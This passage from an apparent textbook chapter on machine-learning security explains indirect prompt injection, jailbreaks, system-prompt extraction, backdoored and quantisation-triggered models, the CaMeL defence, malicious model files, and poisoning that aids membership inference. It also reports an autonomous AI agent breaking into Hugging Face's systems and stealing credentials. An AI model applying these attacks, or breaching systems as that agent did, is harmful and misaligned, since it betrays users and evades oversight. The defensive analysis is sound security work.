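from the three joined end to end. The developers want s and u to determine the task and d to supply facts for it, but nothing in the computation enforces this. If an invoice contains a sentence that reads like an instruction about where to send the money, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text comes from a third party instead of the user.

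Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A developer can put markers around the invoice and train the model to treat the text between them as untrusted, but training only makes this behavior likely, and an unusual document may still override it.

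The framework of Papernot and colleagues covers part of this, because an attacker who sends a hostile invoice, like the wearer of the printed glasses, reaches the model only through the surrounding pipeline. But the wearer of the glasses could only make the face recogniser misidentify a face, while the attacker who sends the invoice can give the model a different task. An assistant that was supposed to read an amount may instead search the mailbox or write to a customer, so the possible damage depends on the tools the company has connected. The person who made the request is often the victim and may never see the text that caused the harm.

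### NIST's three classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems into three main classes.

| Class | Who attacks | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Someone who contributes to the model before the company gets it | Training data or the model's parameters |
| Direct prompting | The system's own user | The request |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Documents, web pages or other material the system reads |

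Supply-chain attacks include poisoning at every training stage. An attacker who contributes to the preference data can plant a word that later makes the model comply with any harmful request. Researchers have also poisoned code-suggestion models to make them suggest insecure code. An attacker can also publish a complete model that contains a backdoor. The NIST taxonomy cites experiments in which such backdoors survived both fine-tuning by the next user and additional safety training. Souly and colleagues considered the evidence on whether backdoors survive inconclusive, so a company cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove one from a downloaded model.

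Testing a downloaded model may also fail to reveal an attack. Developers often quantise a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully after quantisation. A company that tests the published version but deploys a quantised one could therefore miss the harmful behaviour.

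In a direct prompting attack, the user tries to get something the model's owner has forbidden. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks set the model's safety training against something else the model has learned, such as doing what users ask. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. The second kind can work because developers use a much narrower range of text for safety training than for pretraining.

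Attackers can automate the search for a working prompt by having one model write the attempts and another judge the results. They can also use gradients from a model with public parameters to craft text, then try that text on a closed model. This is the surrogate method from evasion attacks. Users may also want the system prompt, which can be a commercial secret. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts.

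Jailbreaks led NIST to add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, to availability, integrity and privacy. It means getting around technical restrictions on how people may use the system. The older categories do not describe this well. If a model gives a user accurate instructions for making a weapon, the service is running, the answer is correct and nobody's records have leaked. But the owner's restriction has failed, and the people at risk may have nothing to do with the system. An attacker who has the model's parameters can remove the refusals by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

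An indirect injection can serve any of the other three goals. It can harm availability by making a model waste time on a pointless task or telling it not to use its search tool. It can violate integrity by causing a false summary, hiding a source or hijacking an agent. It can breach privacy by making the assistant forward confidential mail to the attacker. One planted document in the collection that a system searches can be enough for an attack. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, so the attack spreads like a worm.

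Developers defend against injections by training models to rank instructions by source, marking outside text, and running detectors over it. Each defence lowers the success rate of attacks, but not to zero. If each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The NIST taxonomy also cites a theoretical result that some prompt will trigger an unwanted behaviour as long as the model has any probability of showing it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that developers design applications on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed.

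### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a design of this kind. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, groups it with other system-level defences and describes it as separating data from control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. For the bill-paying assistant it would work roughly like this:

1. A first language model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads off the amount and account number, and pays.
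2. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a security policy. The policy might forbid payments to an account number that appears only in an email.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it before anyone opened the invoice. The instruction can still make the second model return the attacker's account number, and the policy has to catch that.

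*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, found CaMeL the most effective overall. But with no attack under way, CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models tested, presumably in part because some tasks are hard to plan in advance. If an employee asks the assistant to read an email and do whatever it asks, the program depends on text that the first model is not allowed to see. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may use, reduced task completion by up to 7 percentage points.

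CaMeL tracks where a value came from, so its protection does not depend on how the attacker words the injection. A detector may recognise one phrasing and miss another. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL's protection holds only if the policies are correct.

Correct policies are hard to write. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attackers who plant misleading data instead of instructions. In CaMeL's normal mode, with explicit policies on where data may go, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded in strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, where a value affects what happens without being copied anywhere. For example, if the program pays today only when the invoice is marked "urgent", that word affects whether the payment goes out but never appears in it. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real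 systems than for a benchmark. A company that forbids every payment influenced by an outside document would block hostile invoices, but it would also be unable to pay legitimate ones.

That experiment ran on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a flaw in it. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. An agent that ignores the injection still cannot pay, and the benchmark counts this as a failure. Scores for work completed under attack are therefore too low for every defence. This flaw does not explain the drop in completed tasks that *AutoDojo* reports for CaMeL, because those tasks did not include an attack.

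Simpler defences can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the same 2025 paper, a 2024 version of GPT-4o under attack completed about 61% of the original AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 32% with an injection detector, and 70% with the user's request repeated in the input. These figures count every task the agent finished, including any in which it also carried out the attacker's instruction.

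### What changed between NIST's editions

The chapter on generative systems changed considerably between the first edition, labelled 2023 but dated January 2024, and the one of March 2025.

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth goal | Abuse: turning the system to the attacker's own ends | Misuse enablement: getting around technical restrictions |
| What attackers may control | Training data, queries, outside resources, source code | Training data, queries, outside resources, the model |
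| Attacks by the user | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting, which includes direct prompt injection |
| Supply-chain attacks | Code that runs when a model file loads; poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Advice on model files | Scan them and use safe formats | Scan them and treat models as untrusted components |
| Agents | One item in a list of common practices | A section of their own |

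The new definition of the fourth goal is narrower and easier to apply. Using an unrestricted model to write propaganda was abuse under the first edition but doesn't count under the second, because there is no restriction to get around.

In slides about the 2025 edition, its lead author, Vassilev, lists agents, supply-chain attacks, benchmark datasets and an index of attacks among the new material. NIST devoted a subsection of the first edition to model files that run an attacker's code when opened, and classed such flaws as typically critical. The 2025 chapter on generative systems has no such subsection, and this removal matters as much to a defender as the additions. NIST explains that the chapter covers attacks on the statistical, data-based properties of machine learning, and acknowledges that ordinary software risks in the supply chain are also critical. That is a reasonable boundary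 for a taxonomy of machine learning attacks, but a company that used the chapter as its only checklist could overlook the danger in the model files it downloads.

### Code inside model files

Some model files store instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, the standard Python format for saving objects, records the steps for rebuilding an object. Opening the file runs those steps, which can call any function on the computer. Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources, yet developers still share models in this format.

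*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a different threat model from that of a backdoor. The attacker can create and distribute a model file but has no access to the victim's computer. The victim gets the file from a repository or by email and runs it locally. The attacker wants control of the victim's computer (the host), with the victim's permissions. The paper assumes that the machine learning framework (the software library that runs the model) is not malicious, although the attacker may misuse its functions.

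This attack doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so an accuracy test would not detect it. A file can contain an accurate malware detector along with code that sends the victim's passwords to an attacker. Robust training and differential privacy don't help either, because they affect the model's parameters and the harmful code runs outside them.

An attack can start when the victim loads a model file, runs the model on an input, or trains it further. At each of these stages, models running in the same framework perform much the same operations on the computer. For example, a model loading from a local disk should not need to contact a remote server. Digregorio and colleagues use this regularity in their tool, RE-MOAT, which records the running model's requests to the operating system and flags any that are not on a list of expected actions.

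To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, the largest public repository for models. An analyst checked each new kind of action before adding it. The five lists have 4 to 21 entries each. They cover loading and inference but not further training, so the study gives no evidence about attacks that start during that stage.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the first experiment, including several that the researchers built on flaws published in 2025. It had no rules written for any of them. The researchers then collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They left out files that needed additional software and loaded the other 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Some ran commands on the host, and others opened a connection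 that let an outsider control it.

That is about one file in 3,400, but it isn't an estimate for the whole repository. The researchers chose formats that can carry code and tested only what happens when a file is loaded. They inspected only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so they could not have noticed any that it missed.

They also compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study. They relabelled 21 of the malicious files as harmless because these did no damage to the host, and reported results with both sets of labels.

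| Tool | False alarms among 275 harmless files (new labels) | Missed out of 59 malicious files (new labels) | False alarms among 254 harmless files (earlier labels) | Missed out of 80 malicious files (earlier labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
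| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

RE-MOAT makes no errors under one threat model and misses about a quarter of the malicious files under the other. Eighteen of the 21 disputed files do little more than print a message. Digregorio and colleagues correctly argue that these files harm nobody, but a company that wants to reject every file containing unexpected code would prefer the earlier labels.

False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If ModelScan's false alarm rate of 12.7% held for the 77,974 files from Hugging Face, the scanner would raise about 9,900 false alarms, and somebody would have to separate them from the 23 malicious files. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate was measured on a different collection of files.

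An attacker who knows about RE-MOAT could write a model file that does nothing harmful while a tool is monitoring it. Digregorio and colleagues built in no protection against this. They knew of no model file that used this kind of evasion, although malware authors have long used such tricks.

### Safe formats, signatures and isolation

The simplest defence is a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, which NIST's first edition recommended. But such a file cannot rebuild the model by itself, so the user also has to trust separate code that defines the architecture and prepares the inputs.

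A format with a reputation for safety can also be unsafe. In early 2025 a researcher disclosed a way to run code through Keras's file format even with its safe mode on. Hugging Face added detection rules from one security company, but other scanners on the site still missed the attack weeks later. Strict settings can also reject harmless files, which tempts users to turn them off. In the comparison above, PyTorch's weights-only mode rejected 117 of the 275 harmless files.

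A publisher can sign a model file cryptographically so that anyone who downloads it can check who signed it. Like the hashes that protect image datasets, a signature reveals whether someone has swapped the file since, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who signs a malicious model or a thief who has the publisher's signing key. Vassilev and colleagues recommend attesting the origin of both data and models, and combining this with methods that clean them.

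Isolation limits the damage when the other defences fail. The company can load the model in a restricted environment with no network connection, stored passwords or access to other files. Malicious code may still run, but it has little to steal and no way to send it out. Isolation doesn't depend on recognising the attack or on every library being up to date. The second advantage matters because Foundjem and colleagues found clusters of vulnerabilities in machine learning libraries and model hubs that had no effective way of tracking problems and passing on fixes.

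The company can protect its computer by loading the bill-paying assistant's model in a sealed environment, but the assistant still needs access to the mailbox and the bank to do its job. A backdoor in the parameters could misuse that access without running any hidden code, so the company still needs something like CaMeL's policies to protect the bank account.

Datasets can carry code too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), it used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed uploads, then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*,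 cautions that even if no unauthorised package went out, the intruder may still have had the access needed to send one.

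## How weaknesses in data and model reinforce each other

Attackers can combine weaknesses in data and models. Suppose a hospital rates its risks one at a time. It rates poisoning as minor because the few mislabelled records a stranger could slip into its training data would hardly change the model's accuracy. It also rates membership inference as minor because the attack identifies few patients at a low false-positive rate. Each rating may be right on its own, but the combined risk is larger because a few mislabelled records can make membership inference far more effective.

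### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds records before training and can only query the finished model afterwards. The attacker has a copy of someone's record and wants to know whether the training data includes it.

The attacker needs the original record's presence in the training data to make as much difference as possible to the model's output. Adding many correct copies of the record would make the model memorise it, but the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was in the data, so the attacker would learn nothing.

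An attacker who can add training records to a nearest-neighbour classifier can use its predictions to find out whether a particular record is in the data. The classifier gives an input the majority label among the k most similar training records. With k = 5, the attacker adds four exact copies of the target record, two with the right label and two with the same wrong one, and a slightly altered copy with that wrong label. If the original is in the data, the five nearest records are the original and its four exact copies, so the right label wins by three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy is the fifth neighbour and the wrong label wins by three to two. A single query with the target record therefore reveals whether the original is in the data, as long as no other training record is as close to the target as the altered copy.

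Neural networks rarely produce such clean ties, so the attacker instead adds several copies of the example, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong answer, and the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier that pulls the model noticeably back toward the right label. For one photograph of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% with or without the original in the training data. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, that confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and at most 2.4% for models trained without it.

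Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on 250 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They trained 128 models on random halves of the data and used LiRA to infer whether an example was in the training data. They also tried related attacks on census-style records and on a small language model.

| Attack | Measure | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
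| Membership, CIFAR-10 (8 copies) | Members found at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| Membership, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives | 22% | 69% |
| Inferring a person's gender (16 copies) | Women found at 0.1% false positives | 1% | 30% |
| Extracting a six-digit number (64 insertions) | Median number of guesses | 9,018 | 230 |

Eight copies are about 0.03% of the training set. But the researchers attacked all 250 photographs at once, so some training sets contained up to 4,000 mislabelled images and accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. They got similar results with only 50 targets, which suggests that the attacks did not strengthen one another.

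Membership inference normally works best on unusual records, but poisoning the training data makes ordinary ones much easier to identify too. For the 5% of photographs hardest to identify as members, adding four mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies, an attacker who trained no shadow models and used a single confidence threshold for every photograph still found 43% of members. Without poisoning, the same attack did no better than chance.

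The gender result is relevant to the dispute over model inversion, in which critics asked whether an attack had revealed anything beyond ordinary correlations. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, so the model seemed to add nothing. With four or more mislabelled copies in the training data, the attack did better than that guess, so the extra information must have come from the model.

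The language-model result depends on more assumptions. The researchers hid a random number after a passage in about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. In the strongest attack, the attacker chose that passage and inserted 64 copies of it, each followed by zeros, which made the model confident in a wrong continuation. The attacker also trained shadow models. An attacker who knew only about the last eight tokens before the number could still gain from poisoning. However, the models were small versions of GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems.

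Cryptography does not prevent this kind of attack. Two hospitals can train a joint model with secure multi-party computation, which hides each party's records from the other and reveals only the result. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who supplied half of the training data and gave every image the same label. When wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members as training records, the partner could identify 16% of the other party's records, up from 9%. To identify half of them, the partner had to wrongly flag 3% of non-members, down from 24%. The partner can do this while following every step of the protocol, because the protocol does not restrict what data each party supplies.

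Differential privacy limits the attack because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including one that an attacker has poisoned. A less demanding defence caps the loss on each training example. A moderate cap made the targeted attack much less effective, and under that cap, adding more poisoned copies weakened it. But the ordinary attack without poisoning still worked, and the attack by the dishonest partner was unaffected. A much tighter cap reduced the ordinary attack nearly to chance but lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%. Even then, poisoning could triple the attack's success.

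### A rule for predicting combinations

Duddu, He and colleagues collected 40 papers in which one attack makes another more effective, and looked for a general pattern. They describe the attackers as colluding. For instance, an attacker looking for an adversarial example may send the model thousands of queries, and could sell the answers they would otherwise throw away to someone training a copy of the model. But one person can also carry out both attacks in a combination, as in *Truth Serum*, so defenders should take these combinations seriously even if collusion seems unlikely.

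The framework links attacks through shared factors. Poisoning changes the model itself, and three factors describe how:

- the length of the data distribution's tail, meaning how many rare kinds of record the training data contains
- how differently the model behaves on training records and other records, or after training on datasets with different make-ups
- how differently it treats demographic groups

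Attacks on a finished model do not change it, but they give the attacker knowledge. Four factors describe this knowledge: the quality of the attacker's own data, how closely the distribution of that data matches the training data, how closely a surrogate model behaves like the target, and how similar the two models' architectures are.

For each attack, Duddu, He and colleagues recorded which factors its success changes and which factors affect its chances of success. To predict whether attack A will help attack B, an analyst does the following:

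1. Find the factors that A changes and that also affect B.
2. Leave out any that the second attacker does not need help with. Somebody who already has the target's parameters, for example, gains nothing from a surrogate.
3. Compare the directions. If A raises a factor and B benefits from the rise, A should help B. If A raises a factor that makes B harder, it should not.
4. Draw no conclusion if the attacks have no factor in common.

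Here is the rule applied to two combinations that nobody had tested. (The framework's name for property inference is distribution inference.)

| | Model extraction, then property inference | Poisoning, then model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| The first attack provides | A surrogate closer to the target in behaviour and architecture | A longer tail and sharper differences between datasets and groups |
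| The second attack depends on | The attacker's data, and the surrogate's behaviour and architecture | The length of the tail |
| Shared factors | Behaviour and architecture | Length of the tail |
| Effect on the second attack | Helps | Hinders |
| Prediction | The attackers gain by cooperating | They do not |

The first prediction should hold because property inference depends on shadow models, which should be more informative if they behave more like the target. The second should hold because poisoning adds rare records that the target learns poorly, and a copy trained on the target's outputs should learn them even less well.

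### Five experimental tests

To test the first prediction, Duddu, He and colleagues used two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. The attacker had to tell which of two possible proportions of the target model's training data came from a demographic group. The attacker either trained shadow models on their own photographs or created them by querying the target and copying it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50%.

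| Dataset and proportions | Shadow models trained independently | Copied from the target, different architecture | Copied from the target, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 45% or 55% | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| CelebA, 47.5% or 52.5% | 55.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| UTKFace, 45% or 55% | 55.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| UTKFace, 47.5% or 52.5% | 45.5% | 88.0% | 92.5% |

The independent shadow models gave erratic results on CelebA, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 percentage points, but copying the target raised the averages by at least 28 points in every row. Matching the target's architecture added little, so most of the benefit seems to come from matching its behaviour.

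The test of the second prediction is harder to interpret. The researchers trained ResNet models, a common design for image classification, on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They planted a backdoor triggered by a white square and copied each model using between 2,500 and 25,000 queries. With 25,000 queries and the least poison, the copy's agreement with its target on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.6% to 84.4%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 66.6% to 40.1%. With 2,500 queries on CIFAR-10, poisoning made no clear difference.

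These results match the prediction, but the poison had also damaged the targets. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, their accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 33.7% on CIFAR-100. The copies of the poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the models they copied, so the copies' loss of accuracy doesn't show how hard the copying was. The fall in agreement is better evidence, but a model that is wrong about two-thirds of its inputs may be hard to imitate for reasons unrelated to the tail. Someone planting a backdoor would also normally try to keep accuracy unchanged.

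The paper also gives inconsistent poisoning rates, with 0.05% to 0.2% in the text and 5% to 20% in the results table. The higher figures seem more likely, because 0.05% would be only about 12 images, too few to explain a nine-point drop in accuracy.

In the other three tests, an attacker first reconstructed training images from the model's gradients. This requires white-box access, which a participant may have in federated learning, where several parties train a model together by exchanging updates instead of data. A second attacker then replaced part of their own data with these reconstructions and used the mixture to prepare another attack. The table reports area under the curve for attribute inference (0.5 is guessing) and accuracy for property inference.

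| Second attack | No reconstructions | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference, CelebA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribute inference, UTKFace | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Property inference, CelebA, 50% or 10% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| Property inference, CelebA, 50% or 90% | 63.4% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| Property inference, UTKFace, 50% or 10% | 62.7% | 74.1% | about 76% | about 76% |
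| Property inference, UTKFace, 50% or 90% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 75.3% |

Property inference clearly improved, and attribute inference improved a little. But the targets for attribute inference were trained on only 1,000 photographs, and each shadow model for property inference on only 200.

The fifth test, on membership inference, gave the weakest result. The researchers ran LiRA with 64 shadow models against targets trained on 12,500 CIFAR images. At a false-positive rate that appears to be 1%, replacing half of the attacker's data raised the share of members found from 1.5% to 3.5% on one dataset and from 2.5% to 2.8% on the other. There were 1,000 members to find, so the second gain is three images. Replacing 75% of the data lost most of the improvement. Duddu, He and colleagues suggest that imperfect reconstructions act like mislabelled members, whose errors accumulate. That may be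 right, but the rule did not predict it, because the rule gives only the direction of an effect.

### How much the five tests support

All five results agree with the rule, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem because the rule nearly always predicts that one attack will help another. It predicts this for all 30 ordered pairs of attacks on a finished model that the framework considers, and for six of the seven pairs that begin with poisoning. Four of the experiments confirmed this usual prediction. Three of them started from the same reconstruction attack, and all four gave the second attacker better material for preparing an attack, which one would expect to help even without the framework. The fifth experiment, on damaged targets, tested the only negative prediction.

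The earlier papers provide limited support too. Duddu, He and colleagues drew their factors from the literature that the rule is supposed to explain, so the rule was partly bound to fit it. Their tables list 19 combinations that had not been studied before, 14 of which are still untested. They themselves call the rule a guideline that relies on expert insight, and say it rests on correlations whose causes nobody has established.

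The framework is still useful for finding combinations of attacks to test. It would lead the hospital to measure membership inference on a model with a few poisoned records in its training data, as well as on a clean one. It can also help identify where to break a chain of attacks. If several attacks depend on a good surrogate, returning less detailed answers may hinder all of them.

The framework also shows that weak attackers gain the most from working together, since strong attackers already have what a partner could supply. A trust model that treats each partially trusted supplier or customer as harmless on its own may therefore underestimate the threat they pose together.

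### When a defence creates another weakness

Defenders can strengthen one attack while trying to stop another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed how defences against one risk affect others. They conjecture that two causes lie behind most of these side effects. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is memorisation, which they measure for each training record i as

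mem(i) = P(correct on i, if i is in the training data) − P(correct on i, if it is left out).

If models get a record right 90% of the time when they train on it and 30% of the time when they don't, its memorisation score is 0.6.

The table gives the main findings of the survey for five defences. Some rest on only one or two papers.

| Defence | Intended to reduce | Other risks that tend to rise | Other risks that tend to fall |
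|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference, data reconstruction, property inference, unequal accuracy between classes | – |
| Removing outliers | Poisoning | Membership and attribute inference, bias against minorities | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, data reconstruction | Evasion, unequal accuracy between groups | Attribute and property inference |
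| Fairness constraints | Unequal treatment of groups | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute and property inference |
| Explaining each decision | Hidden bias | Evasion, poisoning, model extraction, membership inference | – |

Several entries have exceptions. For example, differential privacy made models easier to evade in some experiments but more robust in others that used different training settings. It hindered property inference only when the attacker did not know the training settings.

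Outliers are often the records that a model memorises most. Retraining the model without them causes it to memorise other records instead, which makes people whose data was relatively safe easier to identify.

Training a model to resist adversarial examples can make it leak more about its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) compared models trained with six such defences against ordinary models. All six defences made membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) easier. Besides the usual attack based on the model's confidence, the paper introduced two new inference attacks that exploit the way these defences work. Leakage depended on the size of the input changes the model had to withstand, on its capacity (roughly, its number of parameters), and on how well its robustness carried over from training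 records to new ones.

A likely cause is that adversarial training fits the model to the worst inputs near each training record as well as to the record itself. This bends the decision boundary, the line between the model's labels, around particular records, which gives each of them more influence on the finished model. If the robustness does not carry over fully to new records, the model behaves differently on them than on its training records, and membership inference exploits that difference. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite a proof that more training data reduces the risk by reducing overfitting, and experiments in which larger models leaked more.

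The survey's list of factors would not have been enough to predict the higher membership inference risk found in the experiments. Adversarial training also moves most training records further from the decision boundary and makes the model rely on more stable features, both of which usually go with less leakage. Of the six factors that the survey links to both adversarial training and membership inference, four point towards a lower risk and two towards a higher one, so counting factors would have given the wrong answer. The collusion framework takes its poisoning factors from this survey and has the same problem whenever two factors point in opposite directions. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing such interactions, notes that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors is still missing.

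A hospital that has made its model robust could add differential privacy to limit the leak, but this can undo some of the robustness. Clipping and noise can leave training records closer to the decision boundary, where smaller changes can cause an error. They can also hide the model's gradients, so a test that relies on gradients may overstate the model's robustness.

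## Choosing and testing defences from a threat model

A defence against one attack may do nothing about another, or may even make it easier, so a defender has to choose defences for the system as a whole. The threat model states which attackers those defences must stop. The following procedure combines the attack surface and trust model of Papernot and colleagues with later advice on testing:

1. List the assets worth protecting and the people who come into contact with the system.
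2. Mark what each person can read and what each can write.
3. Name the goals an attacker might have.
4. Rank the weak points by the access an attack needs and the harm it would do.
5. Choose defences whose assumptions about the attacker match the threat model.
6. Test each defence against an attacker who knows how it works.
7. Record what remains unprotected.

For the ranking, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2019) quotes a rule from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. The risk of a loss is the cost of recovering from it times its probability, and a defender balances that risk against the cost of protection. If recovery would cost $2 million and the attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year, a defence that stops it completely is worth up to $200,000 a year. Hardly anyone knows these probabilities for attacks on machine learning. The access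 an attack needs is a rough substitute, because more people can attempt an attack that requires only a free upload than one that requires a job on the training team.

### The malware detector, step by step

Suppose, using invented figures, that the security company trains its detector on one million files. Of these, 50,000 (5%) come from the public upload site, customers share another 200,000, and the company collects the rest from sources it has checked. The interface returns a score between 0 and 1. Each customer also has a copy of the model on their own machine and can scan files offline.

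The assets are the training files, their labels, the model and the customers' working computers. Five kinds of people can reach them:

| Who | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor to the public site | Nothing in the collection | Up to 50,000 training files, but not their labels |
| Customer | Scores, and the model file on their own machine | Files to scan, and up to 200,000 training files |
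| Antivirus vendor | The files it scans | Labels |
| Author of a public code library | Nothing directly | Code that runs during training |
| Employee on the training team | Everything | Everything |

Anyone can buy a licence, so a malware author can become a customer, with white-box access to the model and the ability to share files for training. Outsiders can therefore contribute 250,000 training files, five times as many as through the public site alone. Under Kearns and Li's worst-case bound, no learning algorithm could guarantee an error rate below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, if an attacker controlled all the public files. If the attacker also controlled the customers' files, the limit would be 0.25/0.75, or about 33%. A single attacker is unlikely to control either share, but planting a backdoor may take only a few hundred files.

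Attackers might want to get malware past the detector, make it block a competitor's program, find out which in-house programs a customer uses, or copy the model. Evading the installed copy ranks highest, because a licence is cheap and a program that gets past one customer's copy gets past all of them. Planting a backdoor through an upload is free, but the attacker has to wait for the next retraining and may not succeed. An attacker needs a copy of a program to find out whether a customer uses it, and the harm is limited to that customer. Sabotage by an employee could do the most damage, but few people could attempt it.

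| Stage | Attacker's access | Weak point | Defence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Can add files, cannot choose labels | Backdoor in the trained model | A second model trained without outsiders' files; an alarm if either model flags a file | Plant 250 files with a trigger, retrain, and scan malware that contains the trigger |
| Labelling | Controls one vendor's verdicts | Wrong labels on chosen files | Agreement among independent vendors; manual checks of a sample | Reverse one vendor's verdicts and count the labels that change |
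| Training | Writes library code | Altered loss or parameters | Fixed, signed versions of all code | Retrain with independently obtained code and compare the models |
| Installed model | Has the parameters and unlimited private queries | Evasion | Adversarial training on altered programs that still work; a separate check of what a program does when it runs | Attack with full knowledge of both defences, directly and through a surrogate |
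| Interface | Sees scores for any file | Membership inference | Differential privacy for customers' files | Measure members found at 0.1% false positives, with and without a few poisoned files |
| Action | Can submit files that resemble a rival's program | A harmless program blocked everywhere | Human review before the detector blocks a widely used program | Try to get 20 popular programs blocked |

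Several simpler defences against evasion won't work here because the attacker has an installed copy of the software. Limiting queries or hiding scores works only if the attacker has to use the interface, and this attacker can run the copy as often as they like. They can also discover secret features by taking the software apart. Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy, but it protects only against the kinds of change the company trains on, so the company has to generate altered programs that still run and train on those.

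Removing outliers would be a poor defence against poisoning, because it assumes that poisoned files look unusual, and an attacker can make them look ordinary. The second model in the table relies on the list of who can write what. An outsider's files cannot plant a backdoor in a model that never trains on them, so malware carrying the trigger still has to get past that model without the backdoor's help. This defence requires a second round of training and causes more false alarms, up to 2% of harmless files if each model wrongly flags 1%. It fails if the "checked" sources are less trustworthy than the company believes.

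Differential privacy suits this system because its guarantee holds even against attackers who have the model's parameters. But adversarial training can make membership inference easier, so the company should run every test on the finished detector rather than on each defence separately.

A test also has to combine the results of different attacks correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 study of defences for image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and taking the most successful one for each input. Suppose one attack gets 200 of 1,000 malicious programs past the detector and another gets 150 past, with 50 programs in common. Reporting only the better attack gives a failure rate of 20%. An attacker who can try both gets 300 programs through, so the correct figure is 30%.

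A useful claim about the detector would state all the conditions, for instance that it catches 70% of 1,000 malicious programs when the attacker has the model file and can add up to one megabyte to each program. The company would then record that 30% got through, that it cannot stop customers from copying the model, and that it depends on its employees being honest.

### The same detector without the installed copy

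Now suppose the company stops distributing the model, so customers must send files to the interface. The attacker who wants to evade the detector no longer has its parameters, and several previously rejected defences become worthwhile.

| Choice | With the installed copy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit queries, return only a label | No use against evasion | Slows evasion and model extraction |
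| Keep some features secret | Fails once someone takes the software apart | Helps until the features leak |
| Watch for attacks in preparation | The attacker works in private | Query logs may show one |
| Train a second model without outsiders' files | Needed | Needed |
| Use differential privacy | Needed | Needed |
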